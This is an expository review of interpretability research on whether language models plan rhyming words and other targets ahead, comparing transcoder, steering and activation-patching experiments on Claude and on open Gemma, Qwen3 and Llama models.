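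The rhyme experiment is one of several examples of unspoken intermediate steps in the paper, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless otherwise specified. Given "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the model's top choice for the word after "Prepared to face the" changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended "morning light".

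An intermediate word changed, and this time it leads to the new ending. "Light" is a likely next word after "the morning" but much less likely after "the coming". It also rhymes with "night", so this edit kept the couplet's rhyme, unlike the edits to "mouse" and "green". Judged by eye, this is a small but good example of replanning.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, takes the result to mean that the model worked out which word most naturally goes before "light".

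The researchers made the swap at every token, including the one where the model chose "morning", so the experiment can't show that a plan at the line break shaped the line, as the Haiku experiments did. The model may have picked "morning" because it goes with "light", which was strongly active at that moment. Still, if the swap had merely pushed the model to write "light", the model should have written it immediately, and it wrote another word first. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" into a user's message, and Claude reported the word when asked about an implanted thought but didn't write it earlier in its reply. These directions evidently don't just make the model write their word at the first opportunity.

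The paper describes the swap for only this one couplet, so it is unclear how often the swap would work on other poems. The paper does report success rates of 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but these are for 50 factual prompts. One of these prompts asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

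A failed swap also wouldn't prove that a model hadn't planned. In another test, swaps between countries changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept. The lens also has directions only for single-token words, so it would miss many possible rhymes. The reviewer adds that errors in the directions probably matter more for editing than for reading, because an edit removes only part of the old concept and adds the error along with the new one.

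### Three tools from one laboratory

The transcoder, the autoencoder and the Jacobian lens fail in different ways. A transcoder can lack a feature for the planned word, the autoencoder's verbalizer can invent a planned word, and the lens relies on an average that may not suit a particular poem. These separate faults are unlikely to have produced the same apparent planning in three models, so it is much less likely that planned rhymes are an artefact of transcoders or a quirk of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

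The "mouse" result in Haiku is the closest to a direct cross-check, because the autoencoder changed the same couplet in the same model and at the same place as the transcoder edits. But the published result is only that the output became "mouse", and doesn't include the words leading up to it.

The three sets of experiments are not independent, though, because Anthropic ran all of them on its own models and Jack Lindsey is an author of all three papers. The choice of poem is also a problem. Without the edit, Opus 4.6 wrote the same line, word for word, that Haiku had written and Anthropic had published in March 2025. Opus 4.6 may have seen the couplet in training and been partly reciting it, which might also explain why so much of the line stayed the same after the edit.

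Gurnee and colleagues reused the carrot couplet to test whether an automated investigator could use their lens to work out what Opus 4.6 was planning. The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder. But the answers used for grading came from the autoencoder paper, so any mistake in that paper would have been treated as correct.

Outside researchers provide some support. The reviewer reports replicating the core claims about the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though those claims are much broader than the rhyme swap. Maar and colleagues, from Potsdam, Utrecht and Google DeepMind, also changed rhymes in open models by steering. The evidence on whether the new wording leads to the new ending in the later Claude models consists of two adjectives, only one of which prepares for its ending.

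## Do the rewritten words lead to the new target?

When Anthropic researchers changed the target in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from "fight" to "light", the model replaced "coming" with "morning", which obviously suits "light" better. Most edited lines are harder to judge by eye, because a reader who already knows the last word can usually find some reason why the words before it fit. Two teams have therefore tested, over many poems in open-weight models, whether the new intermediate words lead to the new rhyme. One found that they do, and the other mostly found that they don't.

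### Why a different line isn't enough

A model that samples its words will often write a different line the second time, even without an edit. Each word also depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can change everything after it.

An edit can even change most of a line without changing its rhyme. Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break before the last line of several short poems, and Gemma 2 2B then began 703 of 720 lines with that word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still keeps the poem's original rhyme with "about".

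The result of this edit could also have been mistaken for a success. "Around" belongs to the rhyme group that Jacopin was trying to induce, and the number of lines ending in that group rose from 21 to 38. But in 34 of those 38 lines, "around" appeared before the final word. Excluding such lines, the count fell from 20 to 4.

Disrupting the activation at the end of a poem's first line doesn't seem to be enough to produce a chosen rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced it with zeros, or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, hardly any second lines had the target rhyme. An activation from a poem with that rhyme produced it in up to 90% of second lines in Qwen3-32B and up to 96% in Gemma-3-27B.

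That control tests the last word, though, and gives little evidence about the words before it. Two of the successful lines Ma and Rui print are "and then she saw a strange and eerie light" and "until they all became a toy". "Strange and eerie" leads to "light" fairly well, but almost any noun could follow "became a".

What we want to know is whether the new intermediate words raise the probability of the new rhyme:

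*P*(new rhyme | new words) > *P*(new rhyme | old words)

It is hard to decide what else should be present when the model supplies the last word. If the poem's first line is still in the input, or the edit is still on, that also pushes the model toward a particular rhyme. The two teams handled this differently, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Steering 23 models towards a rhyme

Maar and Paperno wrote in a request for a small grant on Manifund, a funding site, that Anthropic had provided a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. That is slightly unfair, since Anthropic also tested 25 other poems, but its success rate for those poems counted only last words. Maar and Paperno's team wanted numbers for the intermediate words too, using a method cheap enough to run on many models, and spent roughly $600 to $800 on computing.

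Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Almost every model came in two versions, a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version also trained to follow requests. The team arranged ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", in 20 pairs. Each family served twice as the original rhyme and twice as the target.

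For each family, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines. They used 85 to compute the averages behind the steering vectors described earlier and kept 20 for testing. They added each vector at a single token, multiplied by 1.5 because slightly larger values gave more consistent results than a multiplier of 1, which often worked too. They tried many layers and two positions (the last word of the first line and the line break after it) and kept the most effective combination for each model and pair. They sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, giving 1,000 couplets per condition.

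In nearly all models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed with its prompt. The base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B did substantially worse, but they also rhymed least often without steering.

The vector doesn't seem to work simply by promoting a final token shared by all the words in a rhyme family. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, were single tokens, so they had no separate ending token to share. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines ending in a word that was a single token in every model.

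The vector could also represent a topic as well as a sound. If most of the "-ight" lines ended in "night", their average activation would partly represent darkness. A line about darkness is more likely to end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model is rhyming. The researchers found that one word dominated the training lines for some families, so they replaced those sets with lines spread evenly over 17 words. This should have weakened any topic in the vector but probably didn't remove it, because words like "light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound.

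Jacopin also objects that the same multiplier doesn't produce the same steering strength in every model. In a small rerun, the unscaled steering vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering cut the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. These differences are a good reason not to rank models by how well steering works on them. They matter less for the test of intermediate words, which compares lines from the same model.

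### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues measured whether the intermediate words lead to the rhyme on their own. They deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model supply a new last word without steering. They counted how often this word belonged to the line's intended rhyme family, which for a steered line is the target.

For example, one model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, it is given only "And stood for years, enduring every". This prompt doesn't indicate that the text is a poem or that the last word should rhyme with "brick", so only the words in the prompt can lead the model to an "-ick" word.

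Any rhyme family will occasionally turn up by chance, and families with more common words will turn up more often. The researchers estimated the chance rate by averaging how often the same completed lines ended in each of the other families.

Every model regenerated the original rhyme more often than chance. From lines written under steering, the models regenerated the target rhyme about as often as they regenerated the original rhyme from ordinary lines. In Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close for individual rhyme families. This is the best quantitative evidence that an edit makes open models write words that lead to the new ending.

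The steered result is more convincing than the unsteered one. In an ordinary couplet, a first line about the night makes a second line about stars more likely, and that line may end in "bright" simply because of its topic. A steered couplet keeps a first line written for another rhyme, so the first line's topic does little to help the model reach the target.

The test has a weakness because the model also determines when the line ends. A model could write without regard to the rhyme and end the line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit. The words just before the ending would then predict the rhyme fairly well, even though the model hadn't chosen any of them for that purpose. This may sometimes happen, since Maar and colleagues saw models write a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally have ended. To rule this out as the whole explanation, we need evidence that the edit changes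 a word in the middle of the line.

### From "every trick" to "sun and rain"

The team got some evidence of that kind by running models over the same text with and without steering and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position in the second line. In one couplet, they steered Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight". After the line's first word, "Now", steering changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all". The two sets of probabilities were still similar at that point, but they differed widely by the comma later in the line. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more differences of this sort.

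These measurements show that steering affects intermediate words, but not that the affected words lead to the new target. An early effect wasn't necessarily useful either, since among lines that rhymed reliably, those where steering took effect sooner didn't tend to rhyme better.

In the "brick" couplet, steering changes the continuation to one that fits the new rhyme. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B starts its second line with "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, it is more likely to continue with "every trick". When the researchers steered it towards "-ain" at the line break, it was more likely to continue with "sun and rain".

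In this case, the edited line leads to its last word better than the original line does. "Sun and" leads very naturally to "rain". "Every" hardly leads to "trick", and houses don't normally endure tricks, so the original ending looks like a rhyme the model found at the last moment. Other unsteered lines for the same prompt are just as strained, such as "And stood for ages, strong against the trick."

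To find out how the rhyme reaches the middle of the line, Maar and colleagues looked at the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They subtracted the logit for "every" from the logit for "sun". The result was −2.6 without steering, meaning that the model preferred "every", and 5.48 with it. With steering off and only the two attention heads described earlier set to their steered values, the difference was 4.61, so the heads had recovered 89% of the shift:

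(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

They did the same at one point in each of three other couplets.

| Original continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Full steering | Two heads only | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
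| day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

The two heads were enough to reverse the model's preference in three couplets, but in the fourth the model still slightly preferred its original wording. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the rhyme information from the heads into particular words, and patching those MLPs reproduced almost the whole effect of steering.

The researchers picked points near the middle of the line where steering had a large effect, so these four cases aren't typical. But unlike the regeneration test, they show that information about the rhyme can change an earlier word. The model replaced "every" with "sun" two places before the ending, and "sun" leads to that ending. We wouldn't expect this change if the model simply ended its line at a convenient point.

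In some steered lines, the earlier words lead less clearly to the new target. For example, "quite" is only a weak hint that "sick" is coming. In another experiment on the "brick" prompt, the team steered towards "-ore" with a vector taken from a probe. One steered line was "And stood for years, a testament to yore", and one unsteered line was "And stood for years, a testament to stick". Their first seven words are the same, so this pair shows forward planning at most. The regeneration rates average over steered lines like this one and lines like "sun and rain".

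### A mostly negative result in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had the larger Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models couldn't complete famous couplets from memory. Each model then wrote a second line by always choosing its most likely token. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near-rhymes that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

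For the edit, the researchers needed to find the features that represent a rhyme. Qwen3 often splits a rhyme in two, with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. They used a rule of thumb based on the ten tokens that activate a feature most strongly. The tokens had to be short, no single token could account for more than half of them, and at least seven had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. They inspected the results and found that most of the selected features were relevant to rhyme, but that the rule missed a fair number of rhyme features.

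At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the features for another rhyme, taken from a randomly chosen couplet and multiplied by 7. They chose both multipliers by trial and error. The 8B and 14B models succeeded about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if near-rhymes count.

Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the edit changed the intermediate words more than random sampling would. They counted how many opening tokens each new line shared with the model's original line. They did the same for unedited lines sampled at temperature 1, where the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the edit changed the line no more than sampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, edited lines diverged from the original sooner than sampled ones, even when the edited model always chose its most likely token.

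So chance variation doesn't explain the new wording in the larger models. But a strong edit might disrupt the text generally, and counting shared tokens doesn't show whether the new words lead up to the new target or only result from that disruption.

The completion test described earlier measured whether the rewritten words make the new rhyme a suitable ending ("license" it). With the edit still on, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the original words and the rewritten ones.

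Having the model finish its own edited line under the same edit nearly repeats the earlier experiment. The model should mostly write the same last word again, which would give roughly the same 40%. More surprisingly, the model reached the new rhyme about as often when it had to keep its old words as when it was free to write new ones.

They also turned the edit off and had the model finish both lines again. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time with the original words and about 60% of the time with the new ones. This gap may not mean that the new words make the old rhyme less suitable, because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model originally rhymed, so it was almost bound to rhyme again when given its original words. They concluded that there was no strong backward planning, although the results for the 8B and 14B models leaned slightly towards it.

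### How both results can be right

Qwen3 8B and 14B are in both studies. They passed the regeneration test but showed little or no benefit from the new words in the licensing test. Most of the difference in results must therefore come from the tests and the edits rather than the models.

The regeneration test estimates *P*(new rhyme | new words), with no first line and no edit, and compares it with chance. The licensing test makes this comparison:

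*P*(new rhyme | first line, edit, new words) against *P*(new rhyme | first line, edit, old words)

In the licensing test, the edit is already pushing the model towards the new rhyme when it picks the last word, so a model that improvises well can find a rhyme for almost any line. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing". Given "Soaring above where true joy will" and a push towards "-ight", a model could write "ignite" without needing "bathed in a golden" before it. Similarly, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" very likely on its own, but with "wing" still in the line above, "ring" would also fit and would rhyme.

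New words can therefore lead to the new rhyme without being necessary for it. The regeneration result is evidence that steered models write words that make the target rhyme more likely, but the licensing result is evidence that the edited Qwen3 models reached the new rhyme just as well without those words. Only the regeneration test directly addresses the definition of replanning, though it can't be used to measure how far ahead the model prepared.

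The edits may also have differed in how completely they replaced the rhyme. A rate of 40% left plenty of room for new words to help, but many of the failures may be couplets in which the edit never replaced the old rhyme, and no wording would help with those. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their rule could find, while Maar and colleagues added the whole average difference between two rhymes and searched for the best place to add it. When Ma and Rui replaced everything at the last word of the first line, in all layers, Qwen3 14B produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui used different poems and scored rhymes differently, so the comparison with 40% is rough, but it suggests that the feature edit left some of the old rhyme in place.

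The two teams agree more about what happens inside the models. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The two heads in Gemma 2 9B also have most of their effect towards the end of the second line. If the rhyme influences only the last few words, it can shape a phrase like "sun and rain" but not a whole line.

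Hanna and Ameisen found a few possible cases of this local preparation. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active shortly before the model wrote that word, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". They boosted such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The 14B model sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream". However, at most 10% of its continuations contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

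Claude 3.5 Haiku may prepare further ahead. When the line already began "His hunger was like a starving", the "green" edit gave "green", "gremlin green" and "rat's green" a combined probability of 41%. When Haiku could write the whole line itself, 73% of its lines ended in "green". This comparison resembles the licensing test, and here the freedom to choose new words appears to have helped a lot. However, this is only one couplet, and "like a starving" is an unusually poor lead-in to a colour.

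The target was also a specific word rather than a sound. Dozens of words end in "-ight", so ending a line on one of them takes much less preparation than ending it on "green". Maar and colleagues also tried steering a couplet to end in a specific word, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards rhyme families had. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges only in larger models.

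## Where must the edit be made, and why does it fail in many open models?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the edit changed the ending only when made at the line break. In most open models, it works only a token or two earlier, at the last word of the first line. The two positions hold different information. The last word is the rhyme cue, which the second line has to rhyme with, and it is part of the prompt, whereas the model works out a planned target itself.

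### Cue or target?

In one of Ma and Rui's examples, a poem's first line ends in "fright", and the activation at that word is overwritten with one from a line ending in "fear". The model then writes "and hoped that someone would appear". This doesn't show that the edit replaced a planned rhyme, because a model that plans nothing would do the same. When it reached the end of the second line, it would use the edited activation to choose a word that rhymes with "fear". The edit changes the first line as the model processes it, much as retyping the line would.

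The choice of layers strengthens this objection. In four of the five successful examples they print, Ma and Rui replaced the activation in one of the model's first three layers. At that depth, the vector probably encodes little more than the word itself, and the model can hardly have computed how the next line will end.

An edit to the cue can still reveal planning. If the words in the middle of the second line lead to the new rhyme, the model has prepared for it. But it may have formed its target from the edited cue, just as it would have with a different prompt. In that case, the model has planned from a new starting point but hasn't replanned, because replanning requires an edit to the target.

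This limits what we can conclude from the 23 models that Maar and colleagues steered. All 23 responded to steering at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The regeneration results are evidence that the other models prepare for a rhyme, but not that the researchers changed a plan in them.

The activation at the line break might just be a copy of the cue, so moving the edit there doesn't fully answer the objection. "The last line ended in -ight" and "this line will end in -ight" are almost the same information. Injecting a specific word distinguishes a copied cue from a plan better than injecting a sound does. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at Haiku's line break, 73% of the new lines ended in "green" and only 3% in "sheen". If the edit had made Haiku treat the first line as ending in "green", we would expect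 more words that rhyme with it, such as "seen" or "clean". Haiku does sometimes repeat the cue, as it did with "it" in a third of its unedited lines, but 73% is much higher than that.

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was systematically active on the line break after the first line but not on the one after the second, where no rhyme is due. This hints that the feature does more than record how the previous line ended, because a feature that only did that should be active on both line breaks. The comparable feature they found in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on the line break, and steering there doesn't work in that model.

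### How Gemma 3 27B moves the rhyme to the line break

In May 2026, Ma and Rui reported searching for planning sites in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The first test used probes to predict the coming rhyme. If a model just accumulates information as it reads, a probe on the first word of the second line should do this about as well as a probe on the line break before it. In the largest model of each family, the probe on the line break was clearly more accurate. In Gemma 3, the gap grew steadily with model size, from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

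To see whether the models use this information, the researchers patched activations between five pairs of first lines. The last words in each pair don't rhyme but are close in meaning, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change in rhyme: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", "fright" and "fear". Each prompt included the first three words of the second line. The researchers sampled 20 completions per pair and counted how many ended in the other poem's rhyme.

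The table shows the results for some of the models when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B has a planning site at the line break, although the probes can also read the rhyme there in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

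Patching one layer at a time shows where in the network the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word is highly effective and patching the line break isn't. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word drops sharply and the effect at the line break rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. That figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B show no such shift, and patching the last word works throughout the network.

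Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using far more data. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines when applied between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma, and had no detectable effect in the other two models. So the result doesn't depend on five word pairs or on one editing method.

They then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head did nothing, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word and tested the top ones together. To isolate the route through these heads, they used a two-stage version of patching:

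1. They ran the original poem with only its last word patched, and saved what each head wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original poem again without that patch, and inserted just the saved outputs of the chosen heads at the line break.

Patching five heads made 57% of the lines take the other poem's rhyme, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Patching five heads chosen at random had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the line break. Patching more heads didn't help, and with fifteen the rate fell to 32%.

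The shift happens because the five heads that copy the rhyme to the line break are in layers 28 and 30. Before layer 28, a patch at the line break has little to replace, and the heads then add the original rhyme anyway. After layer 30, the heads have already copied the rhyme, so changing the last word doesn't affect what they copied.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break even when researchers haven't put anything unusual there, which Ma and Rui list as an open question about the same model. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only the last word blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme, presumably by reading it from the line break. It also still rhymed with only the line break blocked, so it doesn't depend on the line break.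 It did best on the regeneration test when it could attend to both.

### A sweep that peaks in the wrong place

In April 2026, Jacopin described an experiment on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as a replication of the Haiku position sweep. As in Haiku, the edit worked at only one position, where it raised the probability of the injected word from almost nothing to 46% in Gemma and 78% in Llama. But that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, rather than the line break. A model that improvises its rhymes should also respond to an edit there, as Jacopin points out in a second paper, published in September, that disputes the earlier reading.

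The September paper splits the Haiku result into three claims: that the edit works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. Jacopin tested these claims on seven model-transcoder pairs, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected "around" at one token position at a time, at eight strengths.

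Only the claim that the edit works at a single position held up. In six pairings that position was the last token, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. The edit had no effect at any line break. In five of the seven pairings, the injected word's probability was below 1% even at the best position, too low to change the text much.

The location of the peak is also weak evidence about rhyme. When Jacopin injected randomly chosen features, most of them also promoted their own top word at the last token, though only to small probabilities. An edit just before the output affects it most directly, whether or not the model has planned ahead.

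The April results had a second problem. The code read the features' activity at the wrong point in the layer, which made rhyme features appear active at the last token. At the right point, their activity was exactly zero. Suppressing an inactive feature doesn't remove anything, so the edit only pushed the model away from one direction and towards another. None of the seven pairings therefore tested the edit Lindsey and colleagues made to "rabbit", which suppressed a planned word that was active.

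The model also had nothing to plan in these sweeps, because only the rhyme word was missing. So Jacopin cut the prompts at the line break before the fourth line, made the edit there, and had the models write the whole line. This test covered three of the seven pairings, plus Gemma 2 2B with a more detailed transcoder that has features for individual words. The models wrote 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without an edit.

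The edit had a strong effect at the start of the line, but the effect rarely lasted to the rhyme. On one Gemma pairing, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines while the rhyme did not change. Llama opened 470 of 540 lines with its injected word, but only four ended in the injected rhyme. With the more detailed Gemma transcoder, none of 720 did. The experiment could have detected a shift as small as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the pairing, so it would easily have caught an effect the size of Haiku's.

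After a similar edit in the same place, Haiku usually put "green" at the end of the line, while Gemma 2 2B wrote "around" immediately. This may reflect a difference between the models, but the two studies also chose features differently. Jacopin searched the transcoders for features that push the output towards a particular word, and it isn't surprising that such a feature makes a model write the word at once. Lindsey and colleagues instead used features that were already active at the line break of some poem. Jacopin accepts that the two ways of choosing features could lead to different conclusions.

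### Replacing the whole line break

Jacopin also tried patching because it avoids the problem of choosing features. The test used pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced each layer's activation at the line break with the corresponding one from the other poem, and the model then wrote the fourth line.

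The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The poem's own rhyme stayed about as common, appearing in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so they contained some information about how the third line had ended, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it for the rhyme.

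Gemma 2 2B reached the expected rhyme in only about 28% of its unpatched lines, so even a perfect edit could probably have moved only a few hundred of the 1,260. The 11 that moved are still far fewer. The controls only cover cases where the patch should have no effect, such as when the other poem has the same rhyme. They don't include a patch at the last word of the third line, which should move the rhyme and would have confirmed that the setup could detect a success. It probably could, since last-word steering worked in every model Maar and colleagues tried.

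Llama 3.2 1B couldn't be used for patching because it rhymed in at most 8% of lines on this kind of poem, so the patching result covers only one small model. The tests with injected features used only four poems for Gemma, three for Llama and one for Qwen3. Jacopin found that models this small rhyme reliably only on a few carefully prepared prompts, which limits how much a larger experiment could add.

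### Is the Haiku sweep still good evidence?

Jacopin also criticises the original sweep because Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical strength for it, and strength greatly affects the result. In the open models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the pairing, and in one model the effect shrank steadily as strength increased.

The choice of feature matters even more. In one Qwen3 pairing, the first feature that Jacopin injected made the target word 3.5 times as likely. A different feature for the same rhyme made it 33,860 times as likely, though its probability was still only 0.9%. Lindsey and colleagues took their "green" feature from one other poem, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether another feature would change the sweep's results, because the model and its transcoder are private.

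These complaints fairly question how precisely we can interpret the size of the effect, but they cast less doubt on its location. If the Haiku result came from steering too strongly with a convenient feature, Jacopin's random controls suggest that the effect should peak right before the rhyme word. In Haiku it peaked several words earlier and was absent everywhere else, which the wrong steering strength wouldn't obviously cause. The better reason for caution is still that the sweep covers only one poem.

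### Why most open models don't respond at the line break

Model size may explain some of the failures, but not all of them. Gemma 3 has a planning site at the line break with 27 billion parameters but not with 12 billion, and Jacopin's models are all very small. However, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are larger than Gemma 3 27B and don't respond to the edit, while Gemma 2 9B is smaller than Gemma 3 12B and does. Jacopin's April paper suggested that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters, but Qwen3 32B (64 layers) and Llama 3.1 70B (80) also have more layers than Gemma 3 27B (62).

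**Differences between model families** fit the pattern better, because both open models that clearly respond are Gemmas. One known difference is that Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the following line break as one token, while Gemma 3 keeps them separate. A line break with its own token might be a better place to store a rhyme. But the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way and have no planning site at the line break, so tokenization alone can't explain the difference.

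Instruction tuning doesn't explain it either, because Maar and colleagues found the effect in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models. The remaining possible explanations are pretraining and architectural details. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time, and Ma and Rui don't claim to know why Gemma 3 27B differs.

**The tools may miss the target.** This is a serious concern for the transcoder experiments. To reduce this risk, Jacopin examined every active feature at the line breaks and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. That check would still miss a target that no feature represents recognisably. Patching also failed, in Gemma 2 2B and in 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested. Those failures are much harder to attribute to the tools, because patching replaces everything at the line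 break, whether or not a feature describes it.

Patching the line break can't rule out a target at another position. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word works even in late layers, where the activation could contain candidate rhymes as well as the cue. If so, these models have an early target, stored one token before the line break. To test this, researchers could take two opening lines whose last words rhyme but suggest different endings for the next line, patch the last word's activation from one into the other, and check whether the next line's ending changes to match.

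**There may be no early target.** This is the best-supported explanation for the Qwen3 models because they retrieve the rhyme from the first line only once they detect that the second is nearing its end, as described earlier. In one couplet that Hanna and Ameisen traced, Qwen3 14B did this about halfway through the second line. Attention makes the first line's rhyme cue available at every later token, so a model doesn't need to store a rhyme at the line break.

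Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why training might not encourage models to prepare earlier. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text, and the preceding words are always the right ones, even if the model's own choices would have left it with no good way to continue. Pretraining therefore penalizes poor preparation only a little. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might change that, because the model then has to continue from whatever it wrote. This could partly explain Haiku's behaviour, but not why the base versions of the two Gemma models also respond at the line break.

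For the smallest models, Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation but no longer presents it as a finding. An earlier version of the September paper did, and reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't show there is none.

A model that fetches the rhyme late can still fit the few remaining words to it. This would explain how Qwen3 8B and 14B can pass the regeneration test even though replacing everything at their line breaks hardly changes the rhyme.

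## Does an edited target change earlier words outside poetry?

Grammar gives a cleaner test than poetry, though it usually involves only one intermediate word. "Accountant" clearly takes "an" rather than "a", while readers can disagree about whether "a powerful" prepares for "habit". Researchers have run grammar tests of this kind on many models, and have also edited targets in story prose, code and step-by-step reasoning. Earlier words often change in these experiments, but few of the experiments replace one target with another and check that the new words fit it.

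### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". About three quarters of the answers need "a". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Of the five models the researchers edited, only the largest (14 billion parameters) wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

At the word "is", the models often had features active for the coming noun. When a model had chosen the right article, the researchers set these features to zero, which made that article less likely. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which made the right article much more likely. Both effects appeared almost only with nouns that need "an". As a control, the researchers made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm,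 but multiplying them didn't help.

The difference between "a" and "an" makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a" without knowing which noun is coming, so the features for "therapist" have little effect on the choice of article. They are still active, and the number of active features is roughly the same for nouns that take "a" and nouns that take "an". A model can evidently represent a target without using it to choose the word before it.

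The fivefold increase also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get "an" wrong. When they got it wrong, they had far fewer active features for the noun than when they got it right. So these models can use the noun to choose the article, but they often don't represent the noun strongly enough beforehand.

All these edits weaken or strengthen a target that the model already had. They are good evidence of backward planning, because they show that "accountant" helps produce "an". But they don't show replanning, because the researchers didn't give the model a new noun.

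### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

The first of two simpler explanations to rule out is that the direction for "accountant" overlaps by chance with the direction for "an" in the model's output, so that boosting one boosts the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the edits with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. Zeroing then did less damage, and multiplying by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, probably the ones they found that promote "a" or "an".

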